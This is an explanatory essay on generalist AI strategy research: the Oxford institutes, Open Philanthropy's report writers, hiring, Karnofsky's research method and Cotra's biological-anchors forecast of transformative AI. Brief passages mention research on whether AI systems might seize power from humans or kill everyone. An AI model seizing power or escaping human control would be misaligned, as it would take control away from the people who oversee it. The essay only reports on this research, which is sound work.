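# Generalist researchers in AI strategy, worldview investigation and macrostrategy

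## What generalist strategy researchers do and where they work

Generalist strategy researchers work on large questions about AI and the future of humanity that cut across several academic fields. Most work for philanthropic foundations and small nonprofits, and until recently Oxford University housed two institutes that did this research. Their employers do not require expertise in every field a question touches, and one person often writes the whole report. The results can redirect a good deal of money, since a foundation that expects powerful AI in ten years will spend differently from one that expects it in eighty.

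A typical question is how fast the economy would grow if AI could do all human work. Growth theory is the natural place to start. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the models that economists have built for this case. (Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) At present machines need workers to run them, so the supply of labour holds output back, and rich economies grow at about 2% a year as technology makes each worker more productive. Now suppose a machine can do anything a worker can. Output becomes

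Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B how productive each is. A is then simply the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Machines build more machines, the shortage of workers no longer matters, and output grows exponentially even if A never improves. If A does improve, growth itself accelerates: the robots double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. The workers' share of income falls towards zero.

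Robots cannot build more land, however, so natural resources would still limit growth. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. In their model with a fixed resource, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to whatever machines cannot replace. That share is now about 67%, since about 33% of income goes to machines, and full automation would reduce it to the 5% for natural resources. The same technical progress would then produce growth more than ten times as fast, raising it from 2% a year to roughly 27%.

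That answer is conditional, and a funder would want to know how likely the condition is. Trammell and Korinek decline to estimate this. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios up to 2030 but doesn't give their probabilities either. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in the mildest scenario and lifts growth to 15% a year in the most extreme. The model takes as assumptions how much cognitive work AI can do and how widely firms use it, and it leaves out politics, catastrophic risks and any rapid advance in robotics. Someone has to draw on machine learning, engineering and political science to estimate the assumptions and account for what the model omits.

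*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports growth forecasts ranging from the modest boost that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects to the 30% a year or more that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks possible by the end of the decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, expects growth of about 5% a year until a superintelligent system kills everyone. Growth theory cannot settle Yudkowsky's forecast, because it depends on whether engineers can control the AI systems they build.

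Economics departments could still become a home for this work, and some economists are trying to take it up. The research agenda in *The Economics of Transformative AI* covers growth, income distribution, geopolitics, AI safety and human wellbeing. But universities hire by discipline, and their funders award grants the same way. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a retrospective on nearly two decades of such work at Oxford, Sandberg (2024) wrote that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and his institute lacked all of these when it began.

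### Worldview investigation, macrostrategy and AI strategy

Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the foundation that has funded much of this research, uses "worldview" for a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour a certain kind of giving. Examples include beliefs about how much a chicken's welfare counts compared with a human's, and about when powerful AI will arrive. A worldview investigation is research meant to settle such beliefs, or at least to put a defensible number on them. The foundation has also paid outside researchers to do this work, giving $188,558 to Epoch, a nonprofit that studies trends in machine learning, for "worldview investigations" about AI.

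Macrostrategy is research on which large-scale problems and opportunities matter most for humanity's long-run future, and in what order to address them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Sandberg quotes, defines it as the study of how humanity's long-term outcomes "may be connected to present-day actions". AI strategy researchers have a narrower subject. They try to work out what situation advanced AI will create and what anyone should aim for in it. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* describes a similar category, "problem-clarifying" research, which it distinguishes from work that identifies or recommends policy options.

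A forecast of when AI will match human workers could carry all three labels. The chicken question is a worldview question that doesn't involve AI. The Oxford researchers also studied whether civilisations "age", which is macrostrategy, but no grantmaker needs an answer this year. An estimate of how many chips China can make next year is AI strategy, but it has little bearing on the far future. People also use the terms loosely. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, says in its 2026 career review, *Macrostrategy research*, that "there's no single agreed term" and that many employers in the field do not use "macrostrategy". It used to call much the same work "global priorities research". Related vocabulary is no more settled. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* contains 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone.

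### Oxford, 2005 to 2025

Bostrom supplied much of the field's way of thinking, including the idea of a crucial consideration. This is a fact or argument that, once taken into account, shows that a plan needs a change of direction, not just an adjustment. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) illustrates it with a hiker who carefully adjusts her route and water supply, then finds that the magnet in her compass has come loose, which makes all the earlier adjustments worthless.

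Such considerations can come one after another, as in Bostrom's example of whether a donor should fund nanotechnology. One argument for funding it is that it could improve medicine and provide clean energy. An argument against is that terrorists could make weapons with it. A reply is that somebody will develop it anyway, so responsible people should do it first. Bostrom went on to consider whether nanotechnology or superintelligent AI should arrive first, and then the goodwill of the scientists involved, and the answer kept changing. The steps draw on different fields, which is a fair argument for generalists, since a specialist could be right about one step and never see the next. But the example should also make generalists nervous, because Bostrom saw no clear reason to think the series ended where he stopped, which leaves the last answer with rather thin support.

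Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. According to Sandberg, the early institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. The word "macrostrategy" came into use there only later. Bostrom (2016) used it in *Macrostrategy* for the problem of maximising the long-term value of present actions.

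The institute was useful on the growth question because one of its generalists surveyed the subject early, though economists still had to work out the economics. Trammell and Korinek credit Sandberg with an overview of explosive-growth models in 2013, before mainstream economists took up the subject. They add that most of the models he summarised did not specify how AI would fit into standard economics, and they wrote their own review to fill that gap.

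Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and at its peak about 40 people worked there. Sandberg reports that much of the second grant remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which administered the institute, had little capacity to hire and then froze hiring in 2020. It was nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. One administrator invented a unit of bureaucratic effort, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small, already approved grant into the institute's account. The faculty also froze fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

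This account comes from insiders, and Sandberg warns that it is not unbiased. He also faults his own side for neglecting university politics and misjudging how people would receive its messages. Others objected to the ideas themselves. The student newspaper Cherwell headlined its report *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*.

A second Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute, opened in 2018 and followed academic custom more closely. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists published widely in peer-reviewed journals, and it trained young economists for doctoral programmes. Trammell was a research affiliate, and his growth review with Korinek appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. Open Philanthropy also gave the institute two grants totalling about £2.4 million for running costs, on top of earlier support. The institute closed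 at the end of July 2025.

Work on these questions has continued since both places closed. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute said that AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised academic centres now pursue them.

### The jobs

80,000 Hours guesses that "only dozens of people" do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. It gives no headcount, but it lists few employers, and most of them are small.

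| Employer | Relevant work |
|---|---|
| Forethought | AI macrostrategy as its main business |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts of how AI will develop |
| ACS Research | Neglected risks, such as a gradual loss of human influence to AI |
| Redwood Research | Mainly technical control of AI systems, with some strategy |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | A "strategic readiness" agenda |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Research and grants on concentrated power and worst-case futures |
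| Longview Philanthropy | Research behind its grants for "better futures" |
| Coefficient Giving | A special projects team for short AI timelines |
| Future of Life Institute | Futures team |
| Foresight Institute | Existential Hope team |
| Rethink Priorities | A worldview team that works mostly outside AI, and a new AI strategy team |

Forethought is the only clear case of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy. Several of the others are grantmakers, where research competes with grantmaking.

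According to the review, candidates should have "research taste" (a sense of which questions matter), the ability to reach reasonable judgements on messy problems, clear writing and a strong understanding of AI. They should also be able to work alone for long stretches on speculative topics. Skill in forecasting or quantitative analysis is helpful but not always essential. Academic jobs require a PhD, but elsewhere there are no fixed prerequisites, and employers often take what the review calls a "non-credentialist" approach. Depth in philosophy, economics, physics or another relevant discipline "could be helpful", but personal traits matter far more.

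The review still counts a place on a top postgraduate programme as evidence of fit, alongside blog posts and research fellowships. Open Philanthropy's *Nine team members share how they found their way to effective philanthropy* gives one example of the job market in Dave Bernard's route. He worked part-time for Rethink Priorities during his PhD and presented his research at Open Philanthropy after a Twitter exchange with its chief executive. He then applied unsuccessfully for three posts there and joined Rethink Priorities' worldview team before becoming a research fellow at Open Philanthropy.

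80,000 Hours describes several drawbacks to this work. Jobs are scarce and employers are very selective. Researchers can seldom check their conclusions against reality, because they theorise about systems and political conditions that do not exist yet. They also tend to be less directly involved in decisions than policy specialists or engineers at AI companies, because their topics are abstract and rarely suggest an immediate policy.

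The review counters this with a "track record of influence". Bostrom and Carl Shulman, for example, wrote early on about whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and the AI company Anthropic now works on the question. Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute advised the UN Secretary-General's office after he published a book on existential risk. But influence is an odd measure of research, and the best reason to distrust it is an example in the review's own notes. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted imminent global famine, a fear that proved wildly exaggerated. The review cites the book as a vivid warning that moved governments, and links it to coercive sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

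80,000 Hours, which recommends this career, has a stake in the field. According to its *Our donors* page, it had raised about £45 million in total by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving is also on the list of employers and funded both Oxford institutes.

### How a forecast gets made and checked

Much of the best-known work concerns AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. One method is to estimate how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer) it would take to train an AI of that ability, then ask when somebody will be able to afford that many. Bostrom did an early version in 1997 and concluded that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Sandberg notes that the method depends on assumptions about the brain's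 computing power and that better algorithms can make its forecasts wrong.

Someone who reasons this way is taking an inside view, a judgement based on their own detailed model. The alternatives are to defer to other people or to use a simple historical base rate, such as how often growth has sped up. Deferring to AI experts is difficult because the Future of Humanity Institute, which pioneered systematic surveys of them, found little consensus. Some funders and researchers therefore also consult superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, although those tournaments mostly score questions that resolve within a few years.

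The other common check is solicited review. The author's employer asks named outsiders, often professors in the fields the report draws on, to write comments, and frequently publishes them beside the report. Readers can then see objections that a journal usually wouldn't publish. But no editor has to approve the report, so it can appear with its reviewers' most serious objections unanswered.

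## Open Philanthropy: research posts inside a grantmaker

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker. It also employed a few people to write long reports about AI, and they produced several of the best-known works by generalist researchers. The foundation collected the main ones in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, and later examined whether AI systems might seize power from humans. Tom Davidson asked whether AI could make rich economies grow ten times as fast. The foundation doesn't present these works as its institutional view. It says "no such view exists", and its staff disagree with each other.

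Cotra joined in 2016, after studying computer science at Berkeley, and first led a grant more than six years later. She told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that her work in between was "very strange" for someone at a philanthropy. She attributes it to her manager, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, who wanted to work out when powerful AI would arrive, how fast it would develop from there and how it might take over the world. She thinks other leaders would probably have paid an outside institute, such as the Future of Humanity Institute or, today, Forethought, to answer such questions. The posts therefore depended heavily on Karnofsky, which became a problem when he left.

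There was also a practical case for research. When a job applicant asked in 2018 how research had affected grants, Karnofsky gave three examples in *Hi, I'm Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy*. Studies of the history of philanthropy had made the foundation more willing to take on daunting problems that need many years of funding. Research on which beings matter morally had led to more than $6 million in grants for fish welfare. Brief reviews of several possible global catastrophes had led the foundation to prioritize biosecurity and AI, and it then gave more than $80 million in those two areas.

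That last example slightly weakens the case for long reports. The foundation called those reviews "shallow investigations", and its first look at AI, in 2015, was one of them. Karnofsky followed it in 2016 with a blog post that argued for at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. The foundation was funding AI safety years before the long reports appeared, so they can't have prompted the decision to fund it, but they could still affect how much the foundation spent and how soon. In a written Q&A in February 2021, Ajeya Cotra said the foundation's priorities would differ depending on whether powerful AI arrived in 2032 or 2050.

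### Karnofsky's method

Karnofsky had developed his way of working at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that he and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, he notes that most of his beliefs rest on trust in other people. For example, he brushes his teeth twice a day but has never read a study on whether it helps. In a minimal-trust investigation, he tries to settle a question with as little of that trust as possible by going through the arguments and evidence himself. Such questions tend to be what he calls wicked problems in *The Wicked Problem Experience*. They are vaguely defined, and the researcher can't say exactly what the goal is or how to tell when the work is finished.

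*Learning By Writing* sets out Karnofsky's procedure in eight steps, using the claim that human life has gradually and consistently got better as an example. He first picks a claim that might be true and would be important if it were. He reads one to three prominent pieces for and against it and talks to people who know more than he does. Then, long before he feels qualified, he writes down an answer and defends it as forcefully as he can.

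Next he lists the weaknesses in his argument. In this example, his charts had all come from books that might be biased, and he had only skimmed the critics who doubted that hunter-gatherers were violent. He chooses the weakness most likely to overturn his answer and reads about it, skipping around in books and papers and rarely finishing one. Then he revises his answer or switches sides. Here he tried arguing that hunter-gatherers had got important things right and that agriculture had ruined them. (He now thinks both versions are wrong.) He repeats these steps many times, until he can no longer easily find flaws in his own argument. Then he asks for comments on a draft, first from people he knows and later from experts and the public.

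Writing early limits how much a researcher has to read. "Has life got better?" splits into a separate question for every measure of wellbeing and every period of history, and anyone who tried to master them all before writing would never finish. Drafting shows which of these questions the conclusion depends on. The drawback is that experts see the argument only after the author has settled the framing and decided what to skip, so an economist who thinks the framing is wrong is less useful than they would have been at the start.

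Karnofsky has no journal's standard for how much evidence is enough, so in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems* he generally aims for the least rigour that would still make a report the best available answer. He gauges rigour by how many hours a critic would need to show that the conclusion is far from correct, or much less well supported than the author claims. Because the answer depends on the critic, he imagines three: the best-placed person in the world, a well-informed person whom one could realistically reach, and a reasonably smart amateur. He recalls that GiveWell became much better at keeping donors around the time when an amateur would have needed at least ten hours to do this.

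That was a sensible first target for a charity evaluator, since donors were the people asking the questions. It would be a poor target for a report on economic growth, because a growth economist can find flaws within minutes that an amateur would miss after ten hours.

The other safeguard is what the foundation calls reasoning transparency. Authors state how confident they are in each claim, what supports it and how much effort they put into checking it, so that readers can tell a month of research from a guess. Open Philanthropy listed a commitment to reasoning transparency among the qualities it wanted when it advertised research posts in 2023. Authors may leave gaps as long as they admit them. GiveWell's reports used to end with a long section of questions for further investigation. Karnofsky would ask his colleagues whether they wanted to spend another hundred hours on a point or write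 down their best guess in a few sentences and add it to that section.

Karnofsky acknowledges the limits of this work. He writes that on any narrow point a hundred people each know a hundred times as much as he does, and that he has no established reviewers or standards to rely on. Half the time he ends up agreeing with conventional wisdom or the experts. He calls the first charity recommendations he produced this way, in 2007, "actually pretty bad". None of the top charities remained in the version that donors came to trust a few years later. GiveWell could recover from a bad first attempt because it kept publishing and donors kept asking questions. Someone who forecasts the 2050s gets fewer corrections, and the decisive ones arrive too late to be useful.

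### The daily work

In 2018 a research analyst at the foundation might review epidemiology, write about population ethics or follow up on a grant. Karnofsky said that managers kept a list of the most important projects and looked for employees who seemed suited to them. Analysts often worked alone and met with their manager about once a week. One of his colleagues told applicants that the work differed from academia because the foundation wanted research to inform its actions "as cheaply as possible" and cut corners where it didn't expect doing so to change the conclusion. That's efficient if the author knows which corners are safe to cut, which may be the hardest thing to know in an unfamiliar field.

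In a podcast interview in early 2021, Cotra said that researchers in an established academic field learn how big a result and how complete an argument they need for a paper. The questions she worked on had no such convention, so it was hard to tell when she was done. Her forecast began as a plan to evaluate an argument from the foundation's technical advisers. They believed that if an AI model the size of a human brain could be transformative, somebody would be able to afford to train one within a couple of decades. Cotra started work in mid-2019, ran into complications, and in September 2020 released a draft far longer than planned. She didn't regret most of the extra work, though she admitted that some digressions take a lot of time and teach one very little.

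Karnofsky tells a worse story about 2007, which he reconstructs from memory. He wanted to check that none of 48 charities' websites had good evidence of the charity's impact. He got through six in the first hour, so the whole job should have taken eight hours. Then he came to a charity that built wells and cited academic research, and he started reading the research. Two weeks later he was a third of the way through the list. He resolved to finish within a week, but by the end of that week he had reached 60%.

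He advises continually recalculating the finishing date from one's actual pace and treating the first deadline as the date by which to set a better one. He credits two further tips to Cotra. She warns against getting pleasantly absorbed in the work, because someone in that state won't stop to ask whether the section is needed. When she reaches a difficult point, she always writes the shortest version of what she currently believes instead of marking it "to do". Otherwise, she might discover much later that she can't defend a point on which half the report relies.

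Cotra had few colleagues who knew her subject well enough to interrupt her. In 2021 she described an organisation where one person thought about timelines and another about biosecurity, each too busy to follow the other's work. Apart from the researchers' managers and a small set of decision-makers, people read the reports less than the researchers would have liked. In 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that she had been lonely for almost her entire time at the foundation. Karnofsky gave her plenty of attention, but like the head of a university laboratory, he discussed each project with the person doing it and didn't combine the projects into something larger.

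So the main reader at Open Philanthropy was also the man who wanted the work done, and he had published his own estimate of AI timelines years before. He may well have been a tough reader, as Cotra remembers a lot of arguing. But few colleagues could check a report in detail, so the checking depended heavily on outside reviewers.

Nobody seems to have expected deep expertise in machine learning. In an interview quoted in *Karnofsky on forecasting and what science does*, Karnofsky says he would look for a "timelines person" with, among other things, a deep familiarity with the science of forecasting and an understanding of what they could realistically say about the world 20 years ahead.

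Cotra was inclined to agree that reasoning mattered more than knowledge of a field, at least in her own "generalist"-type job. Asked in 2021 whether her biggest mistakes came from missing facts or faulty reasoning, she chose reasoning. She said that new facts about the future of AI are hard to collect and hard to connect to distant events, and that those collected in 2021 might be obsolete by 2022. This is a fair point about forecasting. But it's difficult to judge which kind of mistake one makes more, because people often notice their bad reasoning when they reread it, but don't notice a missing fact until a specialist mentions it.

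She also thought she would do her job significantly better if she worried less that experts would think she was dumb for missing something. She might have finished sooner, though worrying presumably helped her catch a few errors.

### The 2023 job advertisement

In autumn 2023 Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 posts across its global catastrophic risks teams. One sentence of the advertisement mentioned a unit that had done worldview investigations for years and worked on broad, speculative questions that bear on the foundation's "macro-strategy". That unit was not hiring. The research post was in a new cause prioritisation team, which compared ways of reducing catastrophic risks and occasionally worked with the older unit.

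The research fellow would search for new areas to fund, evaluate existing ones, work through research questions that grantmakers had no time for, and inform large strategic choices such as how quickly the foundation should spend its assets. The job paid $143,658.71 a year, of which $124,920.62 was salary and the rest was a retirement contribution. The foundation used a survey of other large foundations to set its pay, aiming for the 75th percentile.

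Applicants had to know at least one of the foundation's main catastrophic risk areas, be comfortable with rough calculations where data are sparse, and write quickly. They also had to be willing to comment on colleagues' work "even when that work falls outside one's area of expertise". In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), an online question session for applicants, the team said it required no particular background knowledge. Most of its members had been working on global health and wellbeing less than a year earlier.

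The new jobs were clearly generalist, but they involved a different kind of research from Cotra's. The team was producing many quick calculations and projects that compared AI grants with biosecurity grants. It was also considering regular surveys of senior staff to find out how their views on AI timelines and the probability of catastrophe varied. These surveys would help the foundation plan around disagreements among its staff, whereas a worldview investigation is meant to find out who is right.

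In the same session, Cotra compared her career with the academic one she might have had. By 2023 she would have been a first- or second-year assistant professor, or still applying for such a job. Instead she had written "less-academic reports" in a "home-grown style" about less established topics, and she thought this had made her better known among AI companies, policymakers and perhaps even academic researchers. The drawback was that she had to work out her career path as she went along, without the papers a university would have judged her on.

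### After Karnofsky

Cotra had by then moved from research to grantmaking. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, hundreds of people risked losing grants they were counting on from its charitable foundation. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency funding. Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks. In 2023 she took over the grant programme for technical AI safety research, after all its previous staff had left.

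Karnofsky stepped back around the same time. He took a leave of absence and returned as director of AI strategy, but by October 2023 he was working on independent projects and the AI teams no longer reported to him. Cotra says he left in 2023 and Open Philanthropy says 2024, probably because he stopped managing her some time before he left. He later joined the AI company Anthropic. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that increasingly capable models need.

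After Karnofsky left, leaders' demand for deep research "evaporated a little bit", Cotra says. She wrote a long memo proposing that the foundation develop its own views on which kinds of safety research were likely to work, and she wanted her superiors to argue with her about it. They had less time than Karnofsky and knew less about AI. They were somewhat sceptical, but told her she could do it her way. She then tried to build a team, but the idea was still too vague to hire for, and she suspects she might have got through the grants faster alone. In September 2024 she began a four-month sabbatical.

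Cotra came back to work for Emily Oehlsen, the foundation's president, who had taken charge of its work on catastrophic risks. This suited her much better because Oehlsen needed specific answers and used them, whereas Karnofsky had mostly been interested in the results of a separate project. She still wanted more depth, and after a work trial she joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. She said that if she were starting again, she would probably apply to an AI safety research group rather than a foundation.

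Publishing from inside a funder had also become harder. In its early years the foundation hoped to explain publicly even the grants it turned down, but it soon gave this up. As AI grew into a large industry, the foundation acquired opponents who searched its publications for anything embarrassing. Cotra's instinct was to answer them, as many grantees did, but the foundation had to be more cautious than its grantees because so many projects relied on its money. This caution is a disadvantage for research that relies on publishing arguments and inviting people to attack them.

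Davidson now publishes through Forethought. Carlsmith was still Cotra's colleague when she gave the 2025 interview. Coefficient Giving still does some work of this kind in its special projects team for short AI timelines.

### Whether the homework improves the grants

Cotra believes that "having done the homework" leads to better grants. By her account, most of the foundation's decisions on technical AI safety between 2015 and 2022 depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about the problem. She wanted to be able to explain why a line of research addressed a critical problem, why it might succeed and what success would mean. In her own research, a few months of work usually let her hold a long and intelligent conversation with critics both more and less pessimistic about AI than she was. A grantmaker who knows a subject that well can also work out with the researcher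 which version of a proposed project would help most, and offer to fund it.

She also presents the opposing case fairly. Forming such views takes an enormous amount of interviewing and writing, and the money isn't going out in the meantime. Reasonable people will still disagree afterward, so the foundation will spread its money over several approaches, which it could have done at the beginning by asking a few advisers.

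The foundation hedges a good deal. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it supports experts "who disagree with us and each other". It has funded researchers who found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens. It has also funded the research organisation RAND, which found that the models of the time didn't substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. When it held an essay contest to test its views on AI risk, it gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged them.

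Long research is especially hard to justify if a quick answer would have been nearly as good. One reader of *The Wicked Problem Experience* suggested that this was true of GiveWell, but called the suggestion a provocation and didn't really endorse it. Giving What We Can, another group that recommended charities, had arrived at the Against Malaria Foundation by a much faster process, and the philosopher Peter Singer's recommendations seemed not much worse than GiveWell's after fairly limited research. But these shortcuts worked because global health already had a large literature. Cotra had much less existing research to draw on when she began working on AI timelines.

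Even there, the quick answer has held up well. Berger and Oehlsen say that the 10% estimate from 2016 felt very bold at the time and that some of the foundation's early views now look accurate or even conservative. When they wrote, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the median date for artificial general intelligence at June 2033. This is a weak test of the estimate, because no single event can refute a 10% probability. Still, the estimate, which Karnofsky had set out in a blog post, was a good enough reason to start funding AI safety early.

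The best evidence for Cotra's side is a programme she designed. In late 2023 she decided the world needed better tests of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. Her call for proposals was by far the narrowest and most thoroughly argued that the foundation had issued in technical AI safety. It described what makes a good test, with good and bad examples, and urged applicants to make their tasks much harder and more realistic. The foundation awarded $25 million through it and another $2–3 million through a broader companion call. Cotra is pretty happy with the outcome, but she concedes that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much across ten different areas with far less effort, and nobody has made that comparison.

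A foundation that doesn't know which kind of safety research will succeed can hedge by funding several kinds, but it's harder to hedge how fast it spends its assets. If it saves money for 2045 and the danger arrives in 2030, the money will come too late, but whatever it gives away this year won't be available in 2045. To decide how fast to spend, the foundation needs at least a rough idea of when powerful AI will arrive, which Cotra spent 2019 and 2020 trying to estimate.

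## The biological anchors forecast: one analyst estimates when AI will arrive

Ajeya Cotra's draft report, posted in September 2020, gave 2050 as the median date for transformative AI, so she thought it about as likely to arrive before then as after. Many people in AI safety relied on her estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites a March 2023 survey in which it was the second most common source for people's timelines, after their own inside view. Holden Karnofsky called it the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes.

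Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late. Most of her inputs have held up well, but most of the error came from the one she had studied least.

In her covering note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra warned that she had mostly worked on the structure of the argument and that the numbers were still "very much in flux". She asked readers not to spread the graphs around, partly because the report might well contain errors.

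Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at 20–30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. She then asked the narrower question of when somebody will be able to afford enough computation to train a single model that could do this. She thought it more likely that many AI systems would transform the economy together, as many inventions did in the industrial revolution, but one can at least try to estimate the cost of one enormous training run.

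### Carlsmith's number for the brain

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it to estimate how much computation intelligence takes. She needed to know how many FLOP per second a computer would have to perform to match the brain. Joe Carlsmith had finished a report on this question a few months earlier.

Carlsmith is a philosopher, so he drew his neuroscience from the literature and from interviews with experts. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) summarises the central calculation. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each one passes on a signal about once a second, and handling a signal probably takes about one FLOP. That makes 10^15 FLOP per second. Carlsmith gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17, partly because most experts' figures fell within it.

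Some research suggests that dendrites, the branches of a neuron that receive signals, do computation of their own, in which case counting synapses would give too low a number. Carlsmith discussed this possibility and explained why he left it out. An estimate from 1988 supports a lower number. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood best, and arrived at 10^13 for the whole brain, the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

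Interviews are a good way to find out how far experts disagree, but they can't establish who is right, and Carlsmith's range covers a factor of ten thousand. The width of that range matters less than one would think once the calculation includes growth.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra assumed that an AI would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10^16 FLOP per second. She based this on comparisons between human technology and its natural counterparts, and between AI systems and animals. DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, for instance, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain. A Japanese supercomputer could already perform 10^17 FLOP per second, more than enough to run such an AI. The obstacle was training it, because a model has to work through a vast number of examples before it performs well.

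The number of examples depends on the size of the model. Cotra assumed about 10 FLOP per second for each parameter, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. This gives 10^15 parameters, ten thousand times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3 had. Researchers had measured how the need for data grows with the number of parameters, and extending those trends gives about 10^14 examples. If each example took one second of experience, training would need 10^16 × 10^14 = 10^30 FLOP. In general,

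training FLOP ≈ 10^30 × H

where H is the "effective horizon length" in seconds. This is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. At a slot machine one finds out in a second, while someone who starts a company might wait ten years. Nobody knew which was closer to what a transformative model would need. Cotra considered it the largest uncertainty in her report, and split it into short, medium and long ranges. The middle of the medium range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 30,000 seconds, or roughly a working day. Multiplying by 10^30 gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

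Cotra added three other comparisons, one of them with childhood. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second for about a billion seconds does 10^24 FLOP in total, only slightly more than it took to train GPT-3. If that were enough, somebody should have built human-level AI by accident already, so she raised the estimate a good deal and gave it little weight.

Another comparison is with evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years, or about 10^16 seconds, to produce the brain. Multiplying that by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal gives 10^41 FLOP. The calculation treats every animal as a nematode worm, because the others barely affect the total. Ahuja and Schmidt later got a similar figure, an upper limit of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, by starting from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun.

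The last comparison is with the genome. Evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, rather than directly through all possible brains. Perhaps engineers could do something similar, using only as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

The table combines the medians in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, with the weights that Alexander lists.

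| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
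| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are much too low.

Although the highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest, the extremes hardly affect the forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander notes that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

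### From a training run to a date

All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. To get a date, Cotra projected three trends. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She also expected the computation required to halve every two to three years as algorithms improved.

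One can work out a rough date by hand. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. By 2025 the price of compute has halved twice, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms make each FLOP about four times as effective as in 2020, so effective compute is 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is about twenty million times higher. After 2025, spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, while cheaper hardware and better algorithms each contribute a factor of about 1.32. Together they multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, so it reaches the anchor in 19 years, in 2044.

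Cotra's full model also included the cap on spending and assumed that hardware prices would eventually level off. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In an interview a few months later, she gave her own median as 2055.

Carlsmith's wide range is less alarming than it looks. Suppose the brain does a hundred times as much computation as he thought. The model would then need more parameters and more computation for each example, so training might take 10,000 times as much computation. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, that delays the date by about ten years. This is a serious error, but being wrong by a factor of 10,000 would make most forecasts useless. An error in the growth rate, however, gets worse with every year of the forecast.

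### "Very little research"

Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time thinking about them than about any other main component of her model.

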